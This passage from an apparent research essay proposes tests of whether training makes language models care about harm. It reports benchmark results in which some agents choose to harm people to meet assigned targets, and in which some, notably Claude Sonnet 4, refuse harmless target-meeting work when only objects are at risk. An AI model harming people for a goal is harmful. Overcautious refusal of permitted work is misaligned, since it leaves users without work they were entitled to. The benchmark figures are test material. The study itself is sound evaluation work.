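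chance of choosing the harm = σ(*a* + *bG* − *cH*)

where σ gives a probability, as it does in a probe, *a* is the model's general readiness to go ahead, and *c* is how much the severity of a harm counts. The difference matters because developers can make an assistant look more caring just by making it timid. In an invented example, the assistant is deciding whether to send a payment demand, with *b* = 1 and *G* = 1. The demand might inconvenience the borrower (*H* = 0.5) or leave them hungry (*H* = 3).

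| | Sends the demand despite inconvenience | Sends the demand despite hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (*a* = 0, *c* = 0.3) | 70% | 52% |
| More timid (*a* = −2, *c* = 0.3) | 24% | 13% |
| More sensitive to severity (*a* = 0, *c* = 1) | 62% | 12% |

Someone who tested only the hungry borrower would think the two kinds of training equally good, and would miss that the timid assistant also stops asking for money that borrowers could easily pay.

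Another test is whether the representation causes the assistant to help when helping costs it something. Researchers would give it a recovery target that it will miss if it postpones Friday's payment, then weaken its representation of the hunger and see whether the help disappears. They should also count the runs in which the assistant never reaches a decision. Jaipersaud and Creager separate these with

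rate of harmful action = (share of runs that reach a decision) × (share of those decisions that are harmful)

An agent that reaches a decision in only 25 of 100 runs and an agent that decides in all 100 have the same 20% harm rate if each chooses harm in 20 runs. But the first is far more dangerous when it does decide, because it chooses harm in 80% of its decisions. In the simulated workplaces, low rates of harm came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, and much less from refusals.

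Finally, false alarms shouldn't increase. Simhi and colleagues included a control set in which meeting the target damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

| Model | Chose the harmless option when people were at risk | Met its target when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 87.5% | 44.1% |
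| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks safest in the middle column, but in 87% of cases where only objects were at risk, it did not choose the option that met its target. Most of its caution therefore can't have been concern for people. All the models were somewhat sensitive to the scale of harm, avoiding it more often when it affected 15% of people instead of 5%. Simhi and colleagues warn developers not to train on the benchmark, because a high score could then give a false sense of security. Their warning applies to all five tests, which would become proxies if developers trained on them.

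### How the existing methods have done

Nobody has built loving attention vectors yet, so nobody has run any of the tests on them. Researchers have run some of the tests on the other methods, mostly in forms that don't involve anyone's suffering.

| Method | Unfamiliar wording | Strangers and allies | Proportion | Costly choices | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemplative prompts | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Partly passed | Not faced |
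| Steering while the model runs | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Partly passed | Mixed |
| *HARC* | Partly passed | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Passed |
| Self-other overlap | Partly passed | Not faced | Not faced | Partly passed | Not faced |
| Reasons and stories | Mixed | Not faced | Not faced | Partly passed | Not faced |

The clearest pass is *HARC*'s result on false alarms, which covers harmful requests but not distress. Steering had mixed results on false alarms because some vectors left replies to neutral prompts unchanged and others added warmth where it was out of place. On unfamiliar wording, *HARC*, self-other overlap, and training on reasons and stories each worked in some new cases and failed in others. The documents about animal welfare gave no advantage in noticing harm that nobody had mentioned.

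Four methods partly pass the test of choices that require a sacrifice, because they changed what models gave up, whether points in a game, imaginary money, an item they could steal or an assigned goal. But none of these experiments weakened a model's representation of somebody's suffering and showed that the model then stopped making sacrifices to help. The closest experiment removed representations of principles from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it concerned honesty.

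The columns for strangers and allies and for proportion contain no results. Any of these methods could therefore have left a model giving more weight to harm to allies than to strangers, or as much weight to a late fee as to hunger, without its developers finding out.
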